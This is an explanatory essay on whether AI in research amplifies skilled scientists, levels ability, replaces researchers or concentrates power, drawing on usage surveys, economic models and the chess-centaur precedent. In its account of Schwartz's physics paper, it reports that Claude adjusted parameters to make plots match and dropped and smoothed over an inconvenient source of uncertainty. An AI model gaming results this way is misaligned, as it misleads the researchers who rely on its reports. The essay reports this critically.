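# Does AI in Research Amplify Skilled Scientists, and Who Should Control the Tools?

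## What AI does in research today, and what is in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become an ordinary part of scientific work. Scientists use it to search the literature, write analysis code, predict the shapes of molecules and draft papers, and in mathematics AI systems have solved problems that had been open for decades. OpenAI (2026) reported that, as of January 2026, nearly 1.3 million people a week were discussing advanced science or mathematics with its chatbot, ChatGPT. People often treat two questions about these tools as one: whose ability they increase, and who should hold them. Evidence can do much to answer the first question, but the second also depends on judgements about safety and fairness.

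### The tools and the tasks

Scientists in late 2026 use roughly four kinds of AI tool. The most familiar is the chat assistant, which answers typed requests. A biologist might paste in a paper from a neighbouring field and ask what the study measured. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text.

A coding agent does more with less supervision. An agent is an LLM that uses software tools to pursue a goal, breaking it into steps, carrying them out and correcting errors. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an article based on interviews with ten of the lab's researchers and engineers, gives a typical request: "write me a script to clean and merge these three datasets". Scientists who never learned to program well now get usable code in minutes.

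Specialised models each do one scientific job. AlphaFold, the best known, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure and gives a confidence score for each part of the prediction.

The most extensive tools carry out a whole research project, from question to paper. Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that studies universities, describes systems that generate an idea, write the code, conduct the experiment and make the figures. A user might ask which of two ways of training a small model works better and get back a finished manuscript.

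In practice, these kinds of tools overlap. Agents can call on specialised models, and companies now sell the tools in bundles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched one such bundle, Claude Science, in June (Anthropic, 2026). Mackenzie, in *The Scientist*, described it as a research assistant that analyses and produces code, makes images and suggests laboratory workflows.

A research project involves choosing a question, reading earlier work, designing a study, gathering and analysing data, checking the result and writing it up. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery* advertises help with nearly all of these steps, as well as with finding grants and managing citations. AI helps least with physical work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds virtual laboratories out of AI agents, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but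 not lab experiments* that robots can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. How results are checked also varies by field. A computer can test a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm its predicted function.

### What scientists do with the tools

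Two large studies from the autumn of 2026 give the best picture of daily use. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) is a project of Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It uses automatic filters to separate scientific work from private and classroom use in about 15 million anonymised exchanges with Gemini, Google's LLM. It also includes an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, with data on how often researchers cite them, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

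Nearly half of the scientists in the survey used AI every day. They used specialised models about as often as coding assistants, which a count of chatbot traffic alone would miss. They used LLMs for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and data within a field. Respondents estimated that AI saved them just under seven hours a week on average, and said that most of that time went back into research.

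Faster desk work has shifted delays to other stages of research. About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. In addition, 44% said their main obstacle had shifted over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Economists call a step that holds back a whole chain of tasks a bottleneck. For example, if a restaurant's only oven is already full, peeling potatoes faster won't let it serve more roast dinners.

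Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time verifying its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three-quarters a week.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied a narrower group in more detail. The group was 1,819 academic scientists in an OpenAI programme that gives researchers free access to its strongest models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) gives the details. The sample held 580,186 scientific messages from five weeks in August and September, and 251 participants also answered a survey. Reading made up 27.7% of the average scientist's scientific messages, writing 26.9%, and requests for the AI to carry out a whole piece of research by itself 0.4%. That last share probably understates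 the work that scientists hand over, since one message can start an agent working for hours while polishing a paragraph can take ten messages.

Liao and colleagues found that after about a third of requests, the next scientific message in the conversation asked the model to clarify, check or revise what it had produced. Scientists followed up this way more often when the request called for more expertise. This is a rough measure of how closely scientists supervise the output, because it misses checks made outside the conversation, such as rerunning the code or opening the cited paper, and counts a request to shorten a sentence the same as a request to recheck a derivation.

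Scientists also used ChatGPT to think about what to study. Some 68% had sent at least three messages exploring or refining research ideas, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. They asked the model to improve an existing idea in 36% of these messages, to help with a specific question in 35%, and to propose the question in 23%.

The survey participants estimated that the same work at the same quality would take them 1.9 times as long without AI. The figure was highest for research software, at 2.83, and lowest for administration, at 1.35. Speeding up one task saves a smaller share of the time on a whole project. If coding takes up 20 days of a 100-day project, doing it 2.83 times as fast cuts those 20 days to about seven, and the project still takes about 87 days.

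The two studies' estimates do not fit together well. A scientist who saves seven hours in a forty-hour week does what would otherwise take 47 hours, or about 1.2 times as much work, which is well short of 1.9. Some of the gap may come from the questions, because OpenAI's figure is an average over eight kinds of work that does not account for how many hours each one fills. Some of it probably comes from a selection effect, a misleading difference that arises because the people who adopt something already differed from those who did not. OpenAI's participants had applied for the programme and then agreed to a survey about AI. Google's sample has a milder version of the problem because the team recruited through online panels, which may have drawn in too many frequent users.

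All the time savings are also self-reported. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), doubts them because people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. The same caution applies to the 98% of OpenAI's respondents who expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, because they were guessing how much sooner AI would deliver a hypothetical discovery that would otherwise take ten years.

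Both studies come from companies that sell the tools. The three people who wrote the OpenAI study all work for the company, one as a paid contractor, and the leaders of the Google study work for Google or Google DeepMind. This is a reason to treat the numbers with care rather than throw them out, since the companies hold the usage records and few outsiders have seen any. OpenAI's team sorted messages with an automatic classifier and read none of them, which protected the scientists' privacy but also ruled out checking the results by hand. Anthropic published its own study of research use, *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), in the same month. It has let three outside groups analyse about 250,000 Claude conversations, and it believes theirs were the first public independent studies of any AI company's usage data.

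At least one survey from outside the AI industry has also found wide use of AI among scientists. Researchers at HSE University in Moscow surveyed about 1,200 Russian scientists and found that 85% used AI, as Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026) reported. The evidence on how much scientists gain from using AI is much weaker.

### Four views of who gains

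An average saving of seven hours does not show who benefits. That depends largely on whether a tool complements workers, making their contribution more valuable, or substitutes for them, making it unnecessary. The same tool can do both. Satellite navigation substitutes for a veteran taxi driver's memory of the streets, but it complements the skills of a newcomer who drives well and does not know the town.

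Research also has cases where AI seems to replace part of an expert's work while making other parts more valuable. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He chose two based on his reading and decades of experience. Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that generates and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. The agent chose better candidates than the expert did, which looks like substitution. But somebody still had to pose the problem and run the tests, and a laboratory that can run such tests becomes more valuable when good candidates are plentiful. Google DeepMind chose this example to illustrate its own product, so it doesn't show how often AI outperforms experts.

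There are four competing views of how AI generally affects researchers. The amplification view is that AI raises the output of skilled researchers most, because their judgement is what makes its output useful. The levelling view is that AI will help less skilled or less advantaged researchers most, and so narrow the gaps between scientists. The replacement view is that AI will do the work of researchers, including experts, rather than just assist them. The concentration view is that who benefits depends more on access to the strongest tools than on skill.

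A person can hold more than one of these views, or hold one for mathematics and another for field biology. *Conjecture Machines* makes points that support each of them. It warns that catching an AI's errors can take deep expertise. It also suggests that cheap agents could particularly benefit smaller and poorer institutions, though it expects laboratories' total spending on agents to rise. Alex Davies, a researcher interviewed for the paper, can imagine mathematics becoming a field in which machines make the discoveries and people are left to understand them and decide which questions are worth pursuing.

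### What "the right hands" means

People who disagree about AI in research can still agree that it does the most good in "the right hands", though they may mean quite different things by that phrase.

People who say AI amplifies skilled scientists often mean users who can tell good output from bad. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the work on Co-Scientist, points out that one invented claim on the tenth page of an output can spoil all of it. A user who cannot spot that claim would be better off without the output.

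Others mean accountable hands, where an identifiable person or institution answers for the result and for any harm. In practice, this accountability is loose. Most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but very few authors declare it, according to Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had reportedly used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review. Some providers screen users in advance. OpenAI, for instance, offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to "qualified research organizations".

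A fair selection process can also justify who gets access to AI tools. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) says that the benefits of the most capable AI should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced laboratories. OpenAI then received more than 13,000 applications, for as many as 65,000 seats, and announced a lottery among the eligible applicants for the first 10,000. For the round that opened in late November, it switched to first come, first served, which favours people who hear of the offer early and have time to apply quickly.

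The three meanings conflict. A rich laboratory may be the most competent user of a tool and fully answerable to its university, yet have the tool only because it could pay for it. A lottery gives every eligible applicant the same chance, regardless of who would use the tool best.

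## The case that AI multiplies what experts can do

Some researchers would make better use of an AI tool than others, and proponents of the amplification view argue from this that experts gain most. AI makes it easy to produce candidate ideas, code, analyses and text, they argue, so the value of research comes to depend on choosing good questions and catching errors, which experts do better than other people.

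Senior academics hold versions of this view. In *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026), leaders of King's College London and Loughborough University, argue that AI now affects every stage of research and that every stage still needs somebody who knows the field. They think full automation may be possible in narrow cases but reject it as a general model. They write that AI systems will be tools that "amplify human ingenuity" if researchers stay curious and accountable, and the main risk they see is that researchers disengage. In *Rethinking Research*, Al-Hashimi (2026) calls LLMs "force multipliers" because people decide which questions matter and narrow the search, and AI then explores what is left faster than any person could.

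Both essays mostly discuss how researchers should use AI. Neither gives data on whether skilled researchers gain more from it, so the case rests on argument alone.

### The steps of the argument

Few people dispute that AI lowers the cost of producing candidate work. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) lists the standard economic effects of a cheaper input: people use more of it and find new uses for it, while its substitutes may lose value and its complements may gain value. When printing made copies cheap, scribes lost work and editors had more to do. The amplification view holds that experts are in the editors' position, because their work complements what AI produces.

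Some economic theory supports the claim that value then moves to catching errors. In the model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), checking depends on scarce human experience and on how long it takes to find out whether a result was right. AI output can grow much faster than the capacity to check it. When it does, organisations check only a sample, and the pay of expert checkers can rise.

It is less clear which kind of judgement becomes valuable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates two skills that are both called judgement: deciding what to aim for and evaluating what comes out. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model tools that extend mental ability and find that not every kind of judgement complements them. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), subtitled "From Evaluation Scarcity to Evaluation Abundance", points to the possibility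 that AI becomes good at evaluation too, in which case the scarce thing may be a person who will answer for the decision. Experts would still have a role, but a much smaller one than the argument implies.

When Al-Hashimi tried LLMs in his research, they listed influential papers, open problems and research questions within seconds. The papers were real, although other experts would have picked different ones. Many of the questions repackaged existing work, some of the problems were plausible but wrong, and others were correct but irrelevant. He thinks these flaws would be very hard to spot without knowing the field. But experts don't always choose better than AI. Peltz found that Co-Scientist picked better drug candidates than he did.

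Even if experts do choose and check better, "experts gain most" can mean either that AI adds more results to their output or that it multiplies their output by more. Suppose AI triples everybody's output. An expert who produced six good results a year now produces 18, and a novice who produced two now produces six. The expert has gained 12 results and the novice four, so the gap between them has grown even though both have the same multiplier. The claim that experts have a larger multiplier is stronger, and supporters rarely make clear which claim they mean.

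Studies of customer-support staff and writers found that AI helped the least skilled most. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) contains a possible reply, which is that novices look as productive as experts on measured output because the expert's contribution has moved to checking and correcting, which isn't measured. This may well be true, but it makes the claim that AI amplifies expertise harder to refute, since any study that finds no advantage for experts might have missed that advantage. A fair test would have to record both how many results people produced and how many held up.

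### What a good checker adds

A made-up example shows how much skill in checking AI output can matter. AI offers ten analyses of a dataset, four of which are sound. An expert accepts 90% of the sound analyses and 10% of the faulty ones, while a novice accepts 60% and 40%. On average, the expert accepts 3.6 sound analyses and 0.6 faulty ones, so 86% of what the expert accepts is sound. For the novice the figure is 50%, which is little better than the 40% that would result from accepting all ten without checking.

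Now suppose that AI improves until 9.5 analyses in ten are sound, while the expert and the novice check exactly as before.

| Sound analyses in ten | Checker | Sound ones accepted | Faulty ones accepted | Sound share of what is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Expert | 3.6 | 0.6 | 86% |
| 4 | Novice | 2.4 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 9.5 | Expert | 8.55 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 9.5 | Novice | 5.7 | 0.2 | 97% |

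The expert's lead has shrunk from 36 percentage points to about three. The expert's advantage in reliability therefore depends on AI making mistakes, and it matters less in most work as AI improves.

However, about 3.4% of the analyses the novice accepts are still faulty, against 0.6% for the expert. That difference matters a great deal if the analysis sets the dose in a drug trial, but hardly at all if it decides which of 50 cheap experiments to run first. The novice also rejects almost four in ten sound analyses, but could avoid that waste by accepting everything, and 95% of the results would be sound.

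The example probably overstates the expert's advantage, because it assumes that an expert who catches 90% of frequent errors will also catch 90% of rare ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites vigilance research which found that people get worse over time at monitoring a system that rarely fails. If the expert grew as careless as the novice and accepted 40% of the faulty analyses, 98% of what the expert accepted would be sound, barely more than the novice's 97%.

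### A model of who can use the tools

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) give the most developed economic account of AI as an aid to scientists. Their paper, *AI in Science*, has the same title as Google's study. They ask how much science gains when AI improves but remains a tool that people use.

Their model divides research into many tasks. AI can help with some of these, and with more as it improves. The model has two kinds of scientist. Ordinary scientists know their field but have no training in AI. AI-expert scientists know their field and can also use AI, so only they can do a task with its help. Science needs all of the tasks, and a task that few people work on holds back the rest.

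In this model, the gain from better AI depends on how many AI-experts there are. Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks, shared among 100 scientists. On any task where AI works, an AI-expert produces four times as much as an ordinary scientist. Now suppose an advance in AI raises the number of tasks where AI works from two to three.

If ten of the 100 scientists are AI-experts, going from two AI tasks to three reduces the number of AI-experts on each from five to about 3.3, and total output rises by about 3%. (Total output is the geometric mean of the ten tasks' outputs, the tenth root of their product, so one weak task drags down the total.) If 20 are AI-experts, the same advance raises total output by about 12%. The gain therefore rises nonlinearly with the share of AI-experts. Doubling their number roughly quadruples the gain because the new AI task gets enough people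 without leaving the other two short-staffed.

In the model, as AI spreads to more tasks, AI-experts' wages rise relative to those of ordinary scientists, who lose tasks to them. Training more AI-experts narrows that pay gap and raises total output.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, pair this with a second model, in which everybody can use AI but people differ in their other skills. AI can "open" a task by letting people with general skills do what only specialists could do before, and their example is data analysis in the social sciences. It can also "close" a task by helping only people who already have a rare skill, as it might in theoretical physics. Closing a task fits the amplification view, and opening one fits the levelling view. These economists expect AI to assist scientists rather than replace them, but they do not conclude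 that it always favours the most skilled.

The models support the amplification view less than they may seem to, because they define an "AI-expert" by mastery of AI tools rather than by scientific skill. Even a mediocre biologist who has mastered the tools counts as one. The models are therefore a better argument for training scientists to use AI than for giving AI to the best scientists.

They also assume that scientists remain necessary. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl are open about this, and about the possibility that AI will eventually match human judgement, but they treat it as hard for AI over a period of about ten years. They reserve for people the tasks where data are sparse and somebody has to weigh the context. These include:

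- picking out the anomalies that are worth pursuing;
- guessing at an explanation for a surprising fact, which philosophers call abduction;
- choosing between competing goals, such as a drug's effectiveness and its safety;
- deciding whether the assumptions behind a claim about cause and effect are credible.

One of their examples comes from research on American courts. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan knew that a defendant's appearance predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial, but not which features matter. Their algorithm altered mug shots step by step to make release more likely. People who compared the original and altered faces said the altered ones looked better groomed and fuller. These descriptions put the pattern the algorithm had found into words that other researchers could test.

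### Bottlenecks

A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law gives the gain for a whole project when AI speeds up only some of its tasks:

overall speed-up = 1 / sum of (time share of each task / speed-up of that task)

Suppose a 100-day project consists of 30 days of analysis, 20 of writing and 50 of laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis and writing five times faster and leaves the laboratory work unchanged, the project takes 6 + 4 + 50 = 60 days, a speed-up of about 1.67. Even if AI did the analysis and writing instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so the speed-up could not exceed two.

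The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl cite an estimate by the economist Chad Jones that automating all cognitive labour, which is roughly a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. If a third of the work takes no time and the other two thirds takes as long as before, output is multiplied by 1/(2/3), or 1.5.

Supporters of the amplification view can reasonably reply that AI can reduce the amount of laboratory work without making any of it faster. Agrawal and his co-authors treat scientific productivity as the product of four things: how often a team finds a question, how often it finds an idea, how often a test succeeds, and how many tests a scientist can run. If better candidates double the success rate, the team needs half as many tests. In the example, laboratory work would fall from 50 days to 25, and the project would take 35 days, a speed-up of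 2.9 times. For an experimental scientist, knowing what to test may be worth more than writing up the results five times faster.

The formula allows the largest gains in fields with no laboratory work. Even there, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI accelerates at least 90% of the work.

### A physics paper in two weeks

In the best-known case of an expert working this way, Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physics professor at Harvard University, used Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a research paper in two weeks in December 2025. In *Vibe Physics*, he estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months alone, and one to two years with a second-year graduate student.

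*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) is about the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. The C-parameter describes the debris's shape, from 0 if everything flies out along one line to 1 if it spreads evenly in all directions. A collision that produces three particles can reach at most 3/4, when the three have equal energy and fly apart at 120 degrees. Anything higher requires a fourth particle. Just above 3/4, the usual approximations contain terms that grow without limit. The paper derives a formula that adds up these terms and gives a smooth, usable prediction.

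Schwartz chose the problem because the methods were established and he was confident he could solve it himself. He first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single request, and they all failed. For the second attempt, he decided to give Claude only text instructions, without editing any files or pasting in his own calculations. Claude worked through a plan of 102 tasks, and by the end of the third day it had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

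The draft looked professional, but much of it was wrong. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match. In one plot, it had left out a source of uncertainty that seemed too large and then smoothed the curve. The formula the whole paper relied on was also wrong, because Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed this error at first and needed hours to confirm it. Claude could then fix it after a short instruction. He also had OpenAI's and Google's models check Claude's work, which helped, but in a few places all three missed the same terms.

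Pattison (2026), in *The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science*, a report for Harvard, writes that the supervision involved more than 50 hours, 51,000 messages and 110 drafts. Schwartz also checked the results with his own calculations, which he withheld from the model. Duraisamy (2026) asked physicist colleagues about the paper, concluded that it was not a toy demonstration, and stresses that Schwartz directed the model himself, without an automated system.

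Schwartz's case is strong evidence for one part of the amplification argument, that an expert's knowledge makes AI more useful. A novice would have had the same draft as Schwartz on the third day, but could not have known that its central formula was wrong. The standard checks in the field exposed further errors. Claude did not identify those checks itself, but once Schwartz named them, it did each in about five minutes, where a student might have taken two weeks.

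The case is much weaker evidence of how large the gain is. Nobody wrote the same paper without AI, so the comparison rests on Schwartz's guess at how long it would have taken. Two weeks instead of three to five months is a speed-up of six to eleven times, and his "tenfold" is near the top of that range. No novice tried the same problem with the same tools, so the case cannot show that experts gain more than novices. Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, adds that Schwartz is not unbiased. His essay appeared on the website of the company that makes Claude and does not discuss what the tools cost. A colleague of Natelson's found the tools much less effective on little-explored problems. Schwartz reports that most of his attempts at ambitious problems since then have failed.

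The errors also came from a model that is now a year old, and other models were already doing more by early 2026. Anthropic (2026) contrasts Schwartz's project with another in particle physics, in which physicists worked out small cases by hand and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found a general formula that they had not. A related version of the model then proved the formula in about 12 hours.

Schwartz does not expect experts to keep their advantage for long. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports a talk in which Schwartz predicted that LLMs would surpass human intelligence within five years and said that physics with AI could have "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one Einstein". Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that asking good questions is the essence of physics and that so far only people do it. But both men thought that AI might learn to ask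 good questions within the next decade. If it does, supporters of the amplification view will lose the premise they defend most confidently.

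## Three rival views: AI evens out ability, replaces researchers, or favours the well-resourced

The amplification view depends on three assumptions: that researchers differ mainly in judgement, that machines will not soon acquire that judgement, and that people who have it can get the tools. Each rival view contradicts one of these assumptions.

### The levelling argument

People who hold the levelling view think that many researchers who produce little are short of help, not of judgement. They argue as follows:

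1. Many capable researchers lack feedback, fluent English, coding help or collaborators. They do not lack ideas.
2. AI supplies this help cheaply.
3. Researchers in large, rich groups already have it, so more of it adds little to their work.
4. AI therefore helps most those who had least.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* argues that with AI, output would no longer depend on team size, which would make room for people "locked out by logistics rather than by lack of ideas". In its examples, a professor at a teaching university with no doctoral students could hand the literature search and programming to agents. A researcher in the Global South who works in another language could draft in fluent academic English without paying an editing service. A young scientist with few contacts could manage without a co-author to supply a missing skill. The paper does not predict that AI will change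 tenure, funding or prestige.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, partly agree, although they worry more about the power of AI companies. They think cheap AI systems could give poorer institutions analytical help that only elite laboratories used to have. But they note that some researchers have no reliable electricity or internet, and that most systems work best in English.

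The premise about large groups depends on how many AI assistants each laboratory gets. If AI does the work of one extra assistant per laboratory, a researcher working alone has the capacity of two people and a group of ten has the capacity of 11, so the group's lead falls from tenfold to 5.5-fold. If every researcher can direct one AI assistant, the group's capacity rises from ten to 20 and it keeps its tenfold lead. If laboratories can buy as many assistants as they can afford, richer ones may pull further ahead.

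Even on the most favourable of these assumptions, the argument fails if the researchers it describes lack judgement as well as help. A biologist who asks AI for help with statistics because nobody nearby knows the subject cannot tell whether the answer is right. Most people, however, can judge a text in a foreign language better than they could write it. AI should therefore even out ability most where users can recognise good work that they could not have produced.

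"Those who had least" could mean people who lack resources or people who lack skill. The professor without doctoral students has expertise but few resources. If AI mainly helps people like that, poor universities could catch up with rich ones without novices catching up with experts. A stronger version of the levelling view holds that AI also makes up for missing skill.

### The replacement argument

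Supporters of the replacement view agree that an expert's advantage over AI lies in judgement. They think the advantage is temporary:

1. What an expert adds to AI is judgement about what to try and what has gone wrong.
2. Machines can learn judgement wherever something checks the results, because each check tells them whether they judged well.
3. Proofs, computations and experiments check the results of research.
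4. Expert assistance is therefore a passing stage, which ends when a machine judges as well as the expert and costs less.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defends much of this, drawing on long experience of building robot scientists. One of them, Adam, studied yeast genes. It represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose the experiments that would best distinguish them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Scientists usually regard choosing the next experiment as a judgement for them to make. King considers it settled that machines can do the individual components of science, and thinks the remaining problem is joining them together.

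King's reasons for optimism also support the premise about checking. Science is abstract, like chess and Go, and a given scientific problem needs only limited context. Above all, "nature is honest". An experiment may be noisy or hard to interpret, but the physical world does not try to mislead anyone, as a business rival or an enemy army might.

Two projects from the autumn of 2026 carried out research with very little human direction. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short statement of scope and one standing instruction, to make real, correct and useful progress and not stop. The agents produced results faster than people could review them, and a full review would take months. Gusev asks why institutions would go on paying researchers when they could buy computing time. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026)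 also hand over the management of science. Their society has ten thousand AI researchers, and AI principal investigators compete for grants of computing power. A human "mayor" allocates resources but assigns no tasks. One laboratory in the society reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computing power.

The argument that AI will replace researchers holds only if checking its results is easy and reliable, and both projects had trouble with checking. In Gusev's project, review was the scarce resource, and the laboratories that tested the society of agents' 30% saving do not yet agree about it. If only experts can check results, producing more results creates more work for experts.

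Some judgements may be impossible to check, or impossible to check in time to learn from the result. King thinks people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones, and no experiment measures importance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI will soon do most cognitive work. But according to a summary of his remarks on the website Stellar Moments, he thinks that if any gap in AI's abilities lasts, it will most likely be in work that is hard to verify, such as fundamental scientific discoveries.

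The economics writer Noah Smith suggests a different limit in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He thinks people may already be nearly as good as possible at finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgements, in which case AI would catch up with the best of them but never get far ahead. This limit alone would not protect experts, because a machine that only equals their judgement but can read a whole literature in minutes might still replace them.

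### The precedent of chess

Chess machines went from useless to useful partners for human players, and then to needing no partner. Amodei has compared AI in software engineering to chess. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports that he said in early 2026 that software engineers and AI were in a "centaur phase", in which the pair outperforms either alone. He added that the phase might be very brief.

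In 1998 the chess grandmasters Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer program during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without programs a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the program had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. This fits the view that AI evens out ability, although six games are very few.

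In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and programs enter in any combination. A strong player with a weak laptop outplayed Hydra, a chess supercomputer. But the winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who beat grandmasters who also had programs. By Kasparov's account, they won because they were good at getting the programs to look deeply into a position. They were experts in the tool more than in chess, much like the "AI-experts" in the economic models of Agrawal and his co-authors.

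The human partners' contribution is less clear. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compared 850 performances by human–machine teams from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by programs playing alone, and graded them all with a newer program. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often their moves matched the newer program's choice, but slightly less than half when ranked by average error per move. An even contest would have given them about 50.

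By 2013 the advantage was fading. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), listed the ways in which a person could improve on a program:

- by steering its search towards promising lines;
- by noticing where several programs disagreed and making them look again;
- by managing the clock;
- by setting traps in openings that the other side's program was known to play.

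All but the second became harder to exploit as programs improved, and even the second required people to look deeper and deeper to find a serious disagreement. Some players reported that the human no longer helped at 90 minutes a game but still did with a day for each move.

In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use any program, human help stayed useful for longer. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes beating the Russian champion in 2017 with a prepared move that people and programs had both overlooked. After programs based on neural networks arrived, Edwards won the next world title he describes with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. An earlier champion had finished with 12 more wins than losses. Strong events now sometimes end without a single win.

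Human help was therefore useful for about 15 years in faster games, counting from León, and for at least 19 in slow ones. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports the writer Gwern's remark that no human–machine pairing would stay useful for more than ten years. Chess exceeded that limit, but the partnership did end, and the machines kept improving. According to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the highest rating any person has reached is 2882, while the best programs are above 3600. The difference is nearly as large as that between a beginner and a strong club player.

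### Where research is like chess and where it is not

Chess is a good guide to the parts of research where the rules are exact and results can be checked quickly. Formal proofs are the clearest case, followed by code optimisation. Chess also suggests that people will remain useful longest where there is time to think between decisions, such as between rounds of a slow experiment.

The most important difference between chess and research is that a chess player's goal is fixed. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) treats research as the search for open questions that will enrich a field, which includes judging which of them would lead to substantial advances. A commenter on avturchin's post objected that chess also gives both players full information and a limited set of moves. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each, whereas drug development may take ten years to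 produce one result.

Research also differs from games in a way that protects researchers even if machines become better than they are. A player can make only one move per turn, so a human suggestion is worthless unless it beats the program's. Research results add up, so a chemist who is slightly worse than AI at choosing compounds can still find a useful one that no machine has tested. This protection lasts only while there is more good work than machines can do, and while spending the chemist's salary on computing time would not produce more results.

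Human chess players still have a profession because tournaments forbid them to use programs during play and because spectators enjoy watching people. By contrast, journals have no reason to reserve a category for unaided chemists, and patients don't care who discovered a drug as long as it works. So chess is weaker support than it seems for the hopeful lesson an essay in Persuasion draws from it, that lawyers, doctors and engineers will keep their work and do it better with AI.

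### The concentration argument

If machines do come to replace experts, their owners will matter a great deal. People who hold the concentration view think that ownership matters more than skill already:

1. The strongest AI tools need data, capital and compute (the processing power to train and run them) on a scale that few organisations can afford.
2. A few companies therefore own these tools and set the terms of use.
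3. Leading research depends more and more on them.
4. Those companies therefore decide who does leading research, and on which questions.

Most of the reasoning for this view comes from Chesterman and Loy. They acknowledge that companies have often done important research. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes. But it almost always worked with academic partners, in a system with plenty of publicly funded basic science. AI research now relies on proprietary data and compute that universities cannot get on comparable terms.

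Companies can discourage a topic without forbidding it, because a project on rare diseases, long-term climate adaptation or a language with little digital text has to compete with projects that will obviously make money. Universities ought to take up the neglected questions, but they become less able to as research gets more expensive. Poorer universities often depend on free versions of commercial systems, which the provider can slow down or withdraw. Chesterman and Loy conclude that academics face "less redundancy than irrelevance". Emanuele Pugliese, in United Nations University's *AI could usher in a golden age of research*, warned in 2025 of a divided future in which many public laboratories, especially in the Global South, lack the tools for leading research.

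The argument is weakest where it assumes that whoever owns a tool decides what people do with it. Microscope makers do not choose which cells biologists study. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, but researchers everywhere can look up its predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. The argument works only if leading research needs the strongest models rather than cheaper ones, and if price or company policy keeps many capable researchers from using those models.

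Supporters of the concentration view can fairly reply that DeepMind chose to work on protein folding and to release the results, and could have done neither. Looking up a stored structure also costs almost nothing, while running a thousand agents for a month takes a month of compute. As research moves from looking things up to running agents, budgets will limit laboratories more. Chesterman and Loy mention that researchers can get around this problem by pooling their efforts, as the grassroots network Masakhane does to build software for African languages, but they regard Masakhane as an exception.

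The case that AI favours well-resourced institutions is much stronger if AI can replace researchers. A poor university can sometimes hire a brilliant person, and as long as AI needs brilliant people to direct it, their talent partly makes up for the university's lack of money. If AI doesn't need that direction, the university has to compete on compute and will lose to richer institutions.

### What each view predicts

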